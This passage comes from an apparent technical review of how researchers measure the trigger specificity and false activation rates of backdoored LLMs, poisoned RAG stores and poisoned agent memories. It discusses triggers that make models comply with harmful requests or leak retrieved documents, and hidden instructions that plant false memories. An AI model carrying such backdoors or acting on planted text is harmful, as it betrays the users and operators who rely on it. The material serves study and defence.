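Fogel and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, so that a gibberish string would make it comply with harmful requests. On 115 requests from the HarmBench test set, it complied with 47.8% when the string was present and 0.9% when it was not. Without the string, the clean model complied with 1.7%, so there was no sign of false activation on these requests. However, the researchers tried partial and reordered triggers only on the small model.

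*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tests lookalike triggers on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless three particular Latin words follow. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of requests that had the trigger and none of those without any trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it complied with 7% of requests that ended in a lookalike. Measuring false positives only on requests without any trigger would have shown perfect specificity.

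That result comes from one randomly selected model and depends on how closely the lookalikes resemble the trigger. It can also change with further training. In the experiments on switching from English to German, poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but left clean accuracy unchanged. When the researchers continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 1, while attack success declined slowly. They note that this favours attackers who poison data earlier in training, because the backdoor is then harder to detect.

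Training on clean data did not always make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data from a different dataset, the sentence triggers still had FTRs between 48.62% and 88.09%. This may be because ordinary reviews seldom contain enough of the trigger sentence to teach the model not to react to parts of it.

Some backdoors do not activate on inputs that are close to the trigger in meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hostile sentence if the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not cause this behavior. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and asking the model to play an archaic character did not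 activate the backdoor. These prompts share the triggers' themes more than their wording. The word "DEPLOYMENT" with one bar missing would be a closer match and might activate the first model's backdoor.

### Longer triggers

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested triggers of one to five keywords, which could appear anywhere in a query. One single-word trigger was "OBS", the name of a live-streaming program, and a two-word version added "Twitch", a streaming site. As the triggers grew longer, the false positive rate on the 5,000 general queries levelled off at 0.1%.

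| Trigger length | Qwen-7B | Mistral-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 words | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 words | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 or 5 words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A rate of 0.1% is about five queries in 5,000. Attack success also rose with trigger length, for example from 94.3% to 97.9% for Qwen-7B on streaming questions. Longer triggers therefore look better for the attacker on both measures.

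These figures don't show that the backdoor needs all five keywords to activate. The general queries were not hard negatives (inputs chosen because they are easy to confuse with the trigger), and very few of them would contain four of the five keywords. The clean examples that the researchers matched to the triggered ones in training had no trigger terms, so they didn't train the model to behave normally when only some of the keywords were present. Part of the trigger may have been enough to activate the backdoor, as in Yang and colleagues' first experiment.

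The table counts against the loosest possible rule, that a model reacts to any single keyword in its trigger. Under that rule, a longer trigger would give ordinary queries more ways to set off the backdoor, so the false positive rate would probably rise with trigger length. But a model that needed any two or three of the five keywords could still produce these results. To test for this, a tester would need streaming questions that mention OBS or Twitch but not both, and similar partial matches for every longer trigger.

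### Comments, paraphrases and code structure

A trigger can also be a feature of how a text is constructed. The Trigger Specificity Index comes from experiments that compared this kind of trigger with fixed phrases. The researchers trained 61 versions of a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python code. In some versions, the trigger was a comment in the code, such as a note that someone had reviewed it for security. In others, it was a change that didn't affect what the code does, such as a renamed variable or a number written as a sum. The payload was a line of malicious code. The results below are for models that each had several triggers and were trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

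| | Comment triggers | Structural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Right payload for the trigger | 89.3% | 29.2% |
| Payload of a different trigger | 0.33% | 23.4% |
| Trigger Specificity Index | 268 | 1.25 |
| Any payload on clean code | 2.0% | 17.5% |

The two index values exaggerate the difference. The five structural triggers had only three different payloads. When two triggers shared a payload, a correct response to one also counted as a wrong response because it matched the other's payload. This affected four of the 20 combinations of a trigger with another trigger's payload. Even a model that never confused its triggers would have scored only about 5, assuming that each trigger worked equally often. The researchers say that the shared payloads may hide some of the confusion, but in this calculation they make it look greater.

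The model still often confused one trigger with another. When the code contained a renamed variable, the model produced the right payload 38% of the time and payloads that belonged only to other triggers 16% to 29% of the time.

Models trained on only one structural trigger provide better evidence, because they had no other triggers to mix up. The model trained on renamed variables produced a payload for 58% of inputs with a renamed variable, and for 42% to 50% of inputs with each of the other four changes, none of which had been a trigger in its training. Three of the other single-trigger models behaved similarly. The researchers conclude that these models had learned to react to unusual-looking code in general.

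The paper treats the fifth model, whose trigger was a renamed function, as an exception because it rarely reacted to the other changes. But in the same test it reacted to its own trigger only 5% of the time, so its low rates on the other triggers are little evidence of specificity.

Small edits to a structural trigger had little effect. One trigger was a line that checks an always-true condition and carries the message "verified". Changing the message left attack success at 52% to 55%, and writing the condition differently lowered it to 46%.

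The amount of poisoned data also affected specificity. For comment triggers, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 20% left attack success at about 91% but increased the false positive rate on clean code from 2.0% to 16.5%. Adding more poison than necessary may therefore make the backdoor easier to notice without making the attack more successful.

Paraphrases of the comment triggers sometimes activated the backdoor. The researchers rewrote each comment as an ordinary English sentence with the same meaning and left these sentences out of the training data. Models with a single comment trigger produced the payload for 14.5% to 22% of the paraphrases. In models with three comment triggers, the average rate rose with the share of poisoned data.

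| Poisoned share of training data | Payload on paraphrases | Payload on clean code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.2 points |
| 5% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 16.7 points |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 points |
| 20% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 17.0 points |

The researchers suggest that the model learns a more abstract representation of the trigger when it sees more poisoned examples. Beyond 5%, though, the growth in the second column may only mean that the model misfires more often on all inputs. The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the rates for clean code may come from models whose training did include paraphrases. All these results are for one small model, and a larger one might separate its triggers better.

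Payloads can generalise as well. In one round of TrojAI, researchers trained a model to insert advertisements into its answers, and it wrote new advertisements that were often relevant to the user's question. A tester who searched only for the advertisements in the training data would miss these and undercount both successful attacks and false activations. The code experiments counted only exact matches with part of the payload, so their rates are probably slightly too low.

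### Activation without a near miss

These tests all alter the trigger, but a payload can also appear on inputs that look nothing like it. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received backdoored language models and the exact strings that the hidden triggers would produce, and had to work out the triggers. One score, recall, measured how closely their answers resembled the planted triggers, and another, the reverse-engineering attack success rate, measured how reliably the answers produced the payload.

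*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that challenge participants found high recall much harder to achieve than a high success rate, and had difficulty telling planted triggers from unintended ones. In the challenge results given in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run had a success rate of 98.7% but a recall of only 0.167, compared with 0.14 for sentences drawn at random from the same distribution as the training prompts.

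Strings that nobody planted could produce the payload almost every time. They count as false activations only if the backdoor causes the output. A powerful enough search might also find strings that make a clean model write the same text, so a tester would need to run the search on a clean copy for comparison. Ordinary users are unlikely to type such strings by chance, so they may matter little in everyday use. But a tester who only varies the known trigger can't find every input that activates the payload.

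A backdoor can also make a model easier to attack by other means. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, trained language models to copy out a RAG system's retrieved documents whenever the question contained a trigger word. With Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, this worked in 94.1% of cases on average across four medical datasets. They also tried three prompt injections, which added an instruction to repeat the retrieved text, on the same model after ordinary fine-tuning without a backdoor. None succeeded more than 0.6% of the time on any dataset.

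Peng and colleagues found that their backdoor could make injected instructions more effective even without the trigger. A plausible reason is that the poisoned examples taught the model to copy its context, an ability that injected instructions can exploit. Ordinary medical questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't ask the model to repeat its documents. A specificity test would have to include injections without the trigger.

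The choice of baseline matters because fine-tuning can change a model's response to injections even when the data is clean. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MedQA dataset, clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the strongest injection from 73.2% to 39.6%. If a backdoored version had a rate of 60%, it would appear more secure than the original model, even though the backdoor had added about 20 points compared with clean fine-tuning.

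## How a retrieval step can bring false activations to zero

Poisoned text in a document store can affect an answer only if the retriever passes it to the model. With a weight backdoor, by contrast, every query runs through the altered weights. The false activation rate of poisoned text therefore depends on how often the retriever returns the text and how often the model then acts on it, which a tester can measure separately.

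### The gate equation

If the retriever leaves out the poisoned text for a query outside the trigger set, the model receives the same k passages that a clean store would have supplied, so the prompt is identical to one built without the attack. An unmodified model is then exactly as likely to produce the payload as it was before the attack, and any payload that does appear belongs to the baseline rate.

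False activations can therefore come only from the remaining queries, those for which the retriever does return the text. Let r be the share of untriggered queries on which this happens. Let c be the compliance rate, the share of those cases in which the model carries out the payload because of the text. Then

false activation rate = r × c.

Suppose a tester sends the help assistant 1,000 benign queries. If the retriever never returns the planted note, there are no false activations, even if the model would repeat the false number every time the note was in its input. If the retriever returns the note for 20 queries and the model repeats the number in 80% of them, there are 16 false activations, a rate of 1.6%.

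Very different systems can have the same false activation rate. In the help assistant's earlier test, 30 of the 950 untriggered questions got the false number. The retriever may have returned the note for 40 questions, with the model repeating the false number for 75% of them, or for 600 questions, with the model repeating it for 5%. An operator would want to fix the model's tendency to repeat the number in the first case and the retriever in the second.

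ASR follows the same equation, with both quantities measured on triggered queries. The two compliance rates may differ, because a note about Calder Paper is more relevant when the question is about Calder Paper. Compliance also depends on what actions the model can take. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned memories, tested an attack called AgentPoison on a store of 1,000 entries. The retriever returned the poisoned entry for every triggered query, but GPT-4o-mini acted on it just 20% of the time when it could reply only in text, and 48% of the time when it had tools.

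The equation covers only payloads that the attack causes, so the tester still has to subtract the baseline rate when the payload is a common behaviour. In the Phantom experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues planted a document with an instruction to answer "Sorry, I don't know" to any question about Spotify. Gemma-7B refused 66.7% of those questions with the document in the store and 57.3% without it.

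### A competition with a hard cut-off

Whether the poisoned text gets in depends on its rank. Let s(q) be the score of the k-th best genuine passage for a query q. The poisoned text p reaches the model only if

sim(q, p) > s(q).

Suppose someone asks the help assistant how to order more printer paper. The planted note's similarity to the question is 0.62, which is fairly high because both concern paper. The fifth-ranked genuine passage scores 0.71. With k = 5, the retriever leaves the note out, so the note has no effect on the answer. The same would be true if it had scored 0.70 or 0.10.

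The cut-off depends on k and on the competing passages. If the tenth-ranked genuine passage scores 0.60, the same note is retrieved at k = 10. Competing passages can also keep poisoned text from being retrieved when the trigger is present. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) reports that planted documents aimed at every query containing "iPhone" tended to be retrieved less often, and suggests that genuine documents containing the word may have displaced them.

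A weight backdoor has no equivalent cut-off. Training can make the payload very unlikely on ordinary inputs, but the model still uses the changed weights in every calculation, and it normally chooses its words from a distribution that gives unlikely ones a small probability. The false positive rates in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* never reached zero, however long the trigger. A weight backdoor can still produce a count of zero in a test, as the Llama model with the Latin trigger did on requests without any trigger. But that count means the payload was too rare to appear in the test, while exclusion by the retriever completely removes the attack's influence on that query.

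In their experiment with the Pavia Cathedral article, Xu and colleagues kept the stored documents the same throughout, so the clean and backdoored retrievers can be compared directly. The clean retriever never ranked the article high enough to return it, but the backdoored retriever occasionally returned it because of the rule it had learned.

A retrieval step is also less effective at preventing false activations when the store is small, because any given document is more likely to be retrieved by chance. If the retriever chose five documents at random from 10,000, a given document would be among them only 0.05% of the time. With a personal assistant's 50 stored memories, that figure would be 10%.

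### Conditions for an exact zero

The derivation assumes that the model is clean. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attack that violates this assumption. The attacker fine-tunes the generator, the model that writes the answers, so that a trigger in the query makes it output the retrieved passages in an encoded form. The attack changes neither the retriever nor the documents. A tester who looked for poisoned text in the retrieved passages would correctly find none, but the backdoor would still be in the generator's weights, with whatever false activation rate resulted from its training.

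The retriever must also be clean, or the tester must at least measure r on the retriever in use. Xu and colleagues' results show how a figure from the original retriever could mislead. Their agents could search up to three times per question, so a passage had several chances to appear. For such agents, r should be the share of questions on which the text appears at least once, because the rate per search may be considerably lower.

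The poisoned text must also have no other route into the prompt. Some agents keep a sliding window of recent notes in the prompt, whatever the current question is. Others store memories in a graph and fetch the neighbours of each retrieved entry, so a poisoned entry can arrive through a link even if its similarity score is low. In an ordinary chat, a passage retrieved for one question may stay in the conversation and influence the next answer, even though the retriever would never have returned it for the second question.

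These routes can be hard to see in a system's logs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes memories that an agent requests through a logged tool call from memories that the surrounding software inserts automatically. When the software inserts them, the log may contain no retrieval calls even though the poisoned memory is in the prompt. The tester should therefore inspect the text the model received.

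Finally, the poisoned text, the rest of the store and the index have to stay as they were during the test. If an administrator deletes old documents about ordering supplies, the score of the fifth-ranked genuine passage for the printer-paper question might fall from 0.71 to 0.60. The planted note, still at 0.62, would then reach the model. Replacing the encoder or cutting the documents into chunks of a different length also changes the scores. An approximate index may return slightly different genuine passages after someone adds a document, so the prompt might differ from the clean one even when it doesn't contain the planted text.

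### Attacks that depend on the gate

Phantom relies on the retriever to detect the trigger, and Chaudhari and colleagues' appendix gives an exact condition for this to work. Write f(q) for a query's embedding, v for the document's embedding and s(q) for the score of the lowest-ranked passage retrieved. The attack works perfectly if there is a v such that

f(q) · v > s(q) for every query with the trigger, and f(q) · v < s(q) for every query without it.

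The first half corresponds to a retrieval rate of 100% on triggered queries, and the second half to r = 0 on all others. Whether any v satisfies both depends on the retriever and on the name the attacker picks. Chaudhari and colleagues tested 198 triggers and counted a trigger as viable if the attack succeeded more than once. About half of the triggers were viable.

The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of more than 8 million passages, with k = 5. Each trigger was tested on 25 real queries that contained it, and the test was repeated three times. For the six names in the refusal and biased-opinion tests, the retriever missed the planted document on 0% to 10.7% of queries. When the retriever returned the document, the models usually followed its instructions. For questions about LeBron James, the retriever found the document 96% of the time and Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer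 96% of the time, compared with 0% without the attack. Because the models complied so often, at least on triggered queries, the attack's specificity probably depended almost entirely on the retriever.

However, Chaudhari and colleagues measured retrieval failures only on queries with the trigger. Their paper gives no retrieval rate for queries without it, only one example in the appendix. They installed Nvidia's ChatRTX, a program that answers questions from a user's own files, and gave it about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and one planted document with the trigger "credit". ChatRTX did not retrieve the document when asked about finance tips. This result illustrates the intended behaviour, but a single query is not enough to estimate a rate.

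An attacker can't assume that ordinary queries will never retrieve a poisoned entry. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack on agents' memories, includes a step meant to keep poisoned entries apart from ordinary text in the embedding space. Without this step, ordinary queries could retrieve a poisoned entry as a false positive, and the agent's accuracy on normal tasks fell.

In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how often web agents retrieved a poisoned memory with and without the trigger. These agents carry out tasks on websites and search their memory using a screenshot of the current page. The trigger is a small visual pattern on the page, and the payload is a task chosen by the attacker, such as visiting a decoy site. When the trigger was present, the retrieval rate stayed high as k, the number of memories retrieved, varied, so the poisoned memory ranked near the top. The rate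 stayed low without the trigger. An older attack adapted for comparison also raised retrieval on clean pages, so poisoning the store does not automatically make retrieval selective.

The researchers plot these untriggered rates and describe them as low, with the poisoned memory "rarely retrieved". This supports a selective gate, but not a false activation rate of exactly zero. They also compare how well the agents do ordinary tasks before and after poisoning. Those scores are close to multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests about 17 tasks per test, and some rose by 18 percentage points after poisoning. A test this small and noisy could easily miss a false activation rate of a few percent.

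*MemVenom* also demonstrates the multiplication well, because it tests the attack with parts removed one at a time. The results below are for one agent on triggered pages.

| Version of the attack | Retrieval | Compliance | Payload carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.23% | 97.65% | 93.97% |
| Without the part that makes the model prioritise the memory | 98.31% | 76.47% | 75.18% |
| Without the part that attracts the retriever | 0.00% | 94.12% | 0.00% |

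In the last row, compliance was high, but the attack never worked because the memory was never retrieved. Compliance therefore couldn't be calculated from the experiment's own retrievals, and the researchers presumably measured it by placing the memory in the prompt directly. All these pages had the trigger, so the row describes a failed attack and is no evidence of specificity, but the same arithmetic applies to untriggered pages.

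### Separate scores for writing, retrieval and use

Memory attacks may need a further step, because the attacker often can't write to the memory directly. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a user shows an assistant a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant saves a false memory about the user. The memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand or wants all finished files sent to a certain address. The attack succeeds only if the assistant writes the memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it, so its overall success rate is the product of the success rates of these three steps.

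The researchers tested six models from early 2026. They prepared 200 later sessions of ordinary conversation and 200 in which an agent carried out a task. In half of each set, the user's request was related to the topic of the false memory. The other half, with unrelated requests, served as negatives. For the main results, a separate language model, the memory manager, read each request and picked out the relevant memories. To measure compliance, the researchers placed the false memory in the context of every session, whether or not the memory manager would have chosen it. The table gives the range across the six models.

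| | Related sessions | Unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: memory used once in context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent task: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: memory used once in context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Both rates fall sharply in unrelated sessions, so the model acts as a second filter after retrieval. In conversation, GPT-5.4's compliance rate was 42% in related sessions and zero in unrelated ones. Using the rate from related sessions to estimate the number of false activations would therefore give a figure that is much too high.

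Multiplying the two figures for unrelated sessions can give too low an answer. In a further experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues followed each memory through all three stages. For the agent tasks, the percentages for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 correspond to 311 false memories saved before unrelated sessions. When the researchers put all 311 in context, the agents acted on 39, or 13%. The memory manager retrieved only 55, and the agents acted on 13 of those, or 24%. Probably the manager retrieved memories in sessions where they looked useful, and the agents were more likely to use them in those same sessions. Multiplying the overall retrieval rate by 13% predicts a false activation rate of about 2.2%, while the measured rate was 4.2%. The counts are small, but they show why c in the gate equation has to be measured on the queries where retrieval happened.

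Pulipaka and colleagues also tried ordinary top-k search on 40 to 60 memories. In unrelated conversations, the search returned the false memory 34% to 44% of the time at k = 15 and 3% to 6% of the time at k = 5. Random choice would return it roughly 25% to 38% of the time at k = 15 and 8% to 13% at k = 5, so the search excluded the false memory no better than random choice at k = 15 and somewhat better at k = 5. In unrelated agent tasks, it returned the false memory 98% or 99% of the time at both settings.

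### Which part of the system produced the zero

Either factor in the equation can bring the overall count to zero. In the three-stage experiment, several models never acted on a false memory in 100 unrelated sessions when the memory manager handled retrieval.

| Model and type of session | False memories saved | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, conversation | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversation | 69 | 5 | 0 |
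| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversation | 89 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent task | 3 | 0 | Not applicable |

In the first three rows, the gate let a few memories through, but the model did not use them. The clearest example of this behavior is GPT-5.5, which used the false memory in none of the 100 unrelated conversations in the main experiment, even though the memory was in context every time. GPT-5.4 had the same result. Assistants that load all their memories into every prompt, as the researchers say ChatGPT does, have no gate, so r is 1 and false activations can be zero only if the model does not use the memory.

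The last row is the only one in which the gate produced the zero. The paper correctly lists the compliance rate there as "n/a", because there was nothing to comply with. The overall rate of 0% is out of 100 sessions, but Claude had refused or failed to save the false memory before 97 of them, so the gate was tested on only three memories. When the researchers counted a memory as saved if any version of their attack succeeded, there were seven, and the manager retrieved none of those either. Zero out of seven is still much weaker evidence than zero out of 100.

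A zero from the gate has been shown only for the retriever, text collection and queries tested. In the same sessions, the embedding search retrieved all seven memories that the manager had left out. Changing the retriever had the opposite effect in a test by Chaudhari and colleagues, where a document built for Contriever never reached the top five with DPR or ANCE, even though the queries contained the trigger. Changing the collection made less difference there, since a document built using MS MARCO still reached the top five every time among passages from another dataset.

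When a retrieval step brings false activations to zero, a tester cannot infer that the model would have resisted the false memory had the model seen it. In the main experiment, where the false memory was always in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in six of the 100 unrelated agent tasks and 60 of the 100 related ones.

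## When poisoned text is retrieved for ordinary queries

Poisoned text stays out of the results for an ordinary query only while enough genuine passages outrank it. Suppose the help assistant's store had a single document about suppliers instead of a contact sheet for each firm. For a question about any other supplier, the retriever would return that document and fill the other four places with the next-best matches, probably including the planted note about Calder Paper. This would make r, the share of untriggered queries on which the retriever returns the note, much higher, even though the note itself had not changed.

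### One attack in two collections

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested one kind of attack on two collections: 67,941 posts from Stack Exchange's security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Each attack used two documents. The first, called the sleeper, was mostly harmless text on a subject such as company logins. The second carried the payload, advice on something forbidden, such as bypassing the login. An attack reached its target if both documents appeared in the top k results for one chosen query. It counted as silent if the retriever returned its documents for fewer than 30% of benign queries.

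| Collection | Attacks | k | Reached the target | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum, pilot | 9 | 10 | 44% | 67% |
| Wikipedia, pilot | 9 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Security forum | 50 | 5 | 38% | 62% or 48% |
| Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 articles | 25 | 5 and 10 | 100% | 0% |

In the last test, the retriever returned the planted documents for 92% to 100% of benign queries on average. Thornton counts all 25 attacks as failures because none was silent and concludes that "the corpus itself is the defense". An operator might disagree, since the harmful advice reached the model every time someone asked the target question.

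The silence figures are rough because each scenario had only five benign queries. An attack passed if the retriever returned its documents for at most one of them. An attack whose documents were retrieved for 30% of benign queries would still pass about 53% of the time. Thornton calls the threshold deliberately generous and expects real systems to use one below 5%.

For the 50 attacks on the security forum, the paper gives a silence rate of 62% in one table and 48% in another, without explaining the difference. Both tables show that 19 attacks reached their target and that three of those were silent. Of the 31 that didn't, either 28 or 21 were silent, so most of the silent attacks had failed. The silence rate was 16% among the attacks that worked and either 90% or 68% among those that failed.

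### Why Wikipedia let the documents through

Thornton's explanation is that security terms are unusual in a general collection, so a planted document full of them stands out and the retriever returns it for any benign query with a loosely related word. On a security forum, the same terms are common, which makes the document less distinctive.

This can't be quite right for vector search, because the similarity between a query and a planted document depends only on those two texts. BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, does give rare words extra weight, but the Wikipedia result was the same with vector search alone. The collection instead affects which genuine documents the planted one must outscore. Few Wikipedia articles are about company logins, so the fifth-best genuine article for a question about them probably has a low score, and a planted document can beat it easily. A security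 forum has many posts that would score higher.

If competition is the reason, planted documents should be retrieved only for benign queries close to their own subject. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) provides a loose test with a different attack. It planted 100 documents, each aimed at one question, and the retriever (k = 5) returned none of them for 100 unrelated questions from Natural Questions. General-knowledge questions therefore don't always retrieve planted documents. The benign queries in Thornton's test were probably closer to near misses, since the explanation refers to queries with security-related words.

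The same experiment also shows why a changed answer is poor evidence of a false activation. After the researchers planted the documents, the system retrieved the same set of passages as before for 99 of the 100 questions, but it gave an identical answer to only 85. At least 14 answers therefore changed even though their passages had not, presumably because the model's wording varies between runs.

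The store's size could also explain Thornton's result, because the larger Wikipedia test used only 2,000 articles. The benign retrieval rates allow a rough comparison.

| Collection | Documents | Benign queries that retrieved planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pilot | Apparently all 96,561 | 50–70% |
| Wikipedia, sample | 2,000 | 92–100% |
| Security forum, sample, with a reworked attack | 2,000 | 39–54% |

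The rate was lower in the full Wikipedia collection than in the sample, so the sample's small size probably explains part of the 92% to 100% rate. But the security forum still had a much lower rate than Wikipedia when both collections held 2,000 documents. The attacks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. It supports Thornton's view that a collection's subject matter affects specificity, though the 92% figure exaggerates the effect.

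The design of the attack may also have contributed. As printed, the formula used to word the sleeper rewards similarity to a benign query and penalises similarity to the target query. If the researcher used it in that form, the sleeper was built to appear for benign queries. The definition of silence also doesn't specify whether one of the two documents is enough to break it.

Retrieving the sleeper may do no harm. When Thornton gave five language models the sleeper without the payload document, none produced harmful output, so for those queries r could be close to 1 and the false activation rate still zero. The experiment didn't test the payload document alone, so we can't infer from it how many of the benign retrievals on Wikipedia would have become false activations.

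### The number of passages retrieved

A larger k gives poisoned text more places to fill. Let ρ(q) be the rank of a poisoned text among all stored passages for a query q. The retriever returns the text when ρ(q) ≤ k, so

r(k) = share of untriggered queries for which ρ(q) ≤ k.

With exact search, r(k) can only stay the same or rise as k increases. How much it rises depends on how many queries ranked the text just below the old cut-off. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on unrelated conversations, for example, top-k search returned the false memory several times as often at k = 15 as at k = 5.

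Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested attacked queries in 432 configurations of a retrieval system, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. On average, raising k from 2 to 5 made the retriever return poisoned text for about 9 percentage points more queries. The rise was clearest on HotpotQA, where the rate was close to its maximum at the larger values of k. Raising k must also change the rate for ordinary queries in the same direction, but the size of the change could be very different because the poisoned text was written to match the attacked questions.

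*MemPoison* provides indirect evidence about ordinary queries by comparing its attack on agents' memories with MINJA, an earlier attack that plants false chains of reasoning through conversation. In a plain document store, MINJA lowered accuracy on untriggered questions from 93% to 46% for a personal assistant and from 87% to 44% for a financial one. Under the new attack, accuracy was 90% and 88%, respectively. The paper's explanation is that MINJA's records lie close to genuine ones in the embedding space, so ordinary queries retrieve them too. With five poisoned records in memory, accuracy on ordinary questions fell severely under MINJA as k, the number of records retrieved, increased, but stayed above 90% under the new attack.

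The number of poisoned records had a similar effect. In a memory with 8,000 genuine records, increasing the number of MINJA records from one to four lowered accuracy from about 50% to below 20%. The paper infers false retrievals from this drop in accuracy and doesn't count them, so r is unknown. Some wrong answers may have had other causes.

The evidence is much weaker for the step that keeps the new attack's entries apart from ordinary text. Without that step, the personal, medical and financial assistants were 91%, 92% and 83% accurate. They were 94%, 92% and 88% accurate in another version of the attack, which had a different part removed and in which the retriever never ranked the poisoned entry first, even for triggered queries. The differences of three, zero and five questions out of 100 could easily be chance.

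A higher k doesn't always mean more false activations, because the false activation rate also depends on the compliance rate, c. Extra genuine passages can make the model less likely to follow the poisoned text. On triggered queries with five poisoned records, the success rate of the older attacks peaked at around k = 5 and then fell, because every further passage was genuine. The same could happen on ordinary queries, with r rising and c falling as k increases.

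A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison*, varies k, the number of records retrieved per query, for dormant records, which are memories meant to cause harm only in a certain situation. It has 1,227 test cases, and its main experiments use k = 3. The payload became more common as k increased. The rise was steepest for attacks split across several harmless-looking records, since the model needs to see all the pieces together.

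The benchmark's experiments varied k only for queries meant to activate the poisoned records. Accuracy in clean runs hardly changed once k was at least 1, but those runs had no poisoned records in memory. The stable accuracy therefore shows that a larger k did not harm ordinary performance, not that dormant records leave ordinary queries unaffected.

### The size of the store

If the poisoned text stays the same, adding genuine documents can raise the score it has to beat but can't lower it, so r falls or stays the same, at least with exact search. It falls only if the new documents score highly for the same queries. Adding 10,000 holiday rules to the help assistant's store would do nothing to keep the Calder Paper note away from questions about other suppliers, but five good documents about those suppliers might be enough.

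The benchmark tested larger memories on two existing systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. About a tenth of the added records came from the same field of work as the test case. As the history grew from 50 to 500 records, the overall rate at which poisoned memories changed the agent's behaviour fell by 11 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy without poisoning also fell, by 1 to 8 points, so the added records probably pushed out both useful and poisoned memories. These figures are for triggered queries, and the payload still appeared in 39% to 44% of cases at 500 records.

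Growth in the document store may have almost no effect on a well-placed poisoned entry. *MemPoison* increased the number of genuine records from 1,000 to 7,000, and triggered queries still retrieved its single poisoned record more than 95% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed near 90%. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) extends this kind of test to stores of up to a million documents, with 5,000 unseen queries on each attacked topic. Its retrieval success rate counts only queries on the attacked topic, so testing specificity at that scale would also require queries on other topics.

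### The retriever, and an attack that never fires

Xu and colleagues' backdoored retrievers sometimes returned the attacker's article for the wrong question because their weights had been altered, but unaltered retrievers also differ in how often they return poisoned text. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, BM25, a keyword search, returned poisoned text for a larger share of attacked queries than two other retrievers did. The share was about 17 percentage points lower for a retriever that follows links between documents and about 4 points lower for a vector search. Each poisoned document opened with a sentence containing the target question, which favors a keyword search. The three retrievers could rank differently on poisoned documents without that shared wording.

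Thornton tested a hybrid retriever, which adds a vector score and a BM25 score:

score = α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score),

with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. The original attack had been optimised only for vector search. Thornton then reworked it to match keywords as well and tried it on the sample of 2,000 forum posts.

| Attack | Retriever | Reached the target | Silent |
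|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vector only | 38% | 48% |
| Original | Hybrid, α = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Reworked | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Reworked | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Reworked | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

The original attack on the hybrid retriever has the best specificity in the table, at 100%, but it is useless to the attacker because the retriever never returned both documents for the target query. Any attack that never fires has perfect specificity, so the 100% is correct but doesn't show whether the attack can distinguish its target from other queries.

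Once the attack worked again, most versions of it were no longer silent. The smaller store may explain part of this decline, because Thornton had tested the original attack on the full forum. Comparing α values is more reliable because all three rows used the same sample. In those rows, a larger share of keyword matching made the reworked attack quieter without making it miss the target.

Poisoned documents moved to a different system can also cause no false activations because the retriever doesn't return them. Thornton planted three attacks, written for other collections, among a security company's 156,777 documents, and the retriever returned none of them for their target queries. After Thornton adapted the documents to the system's encoder, all three ranked first or second. A specificity test with the unadapted documents would have found no false activations, however many ordinary queries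 the tester used.

Hybrid search doesn't always weaken an attack. On the Wikipedia sample, it returned both documents for the target at every setting, and no attack was silent. In the *MemPoison* benchmark's tests on Mem0, poisoned memories were more effective with hybrid search than with vector search. With 500 records and GPT-5, dormant memories changed the agent's behaviour in 50% of triggered cases with hybrid search and 32% with vector search. These memories were ordinary sentences about the task, so they probably shared keywords with the later request. Thornton's original documents apparently shared too few keywords with their target queries.

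### Queries that an agent writes for itself

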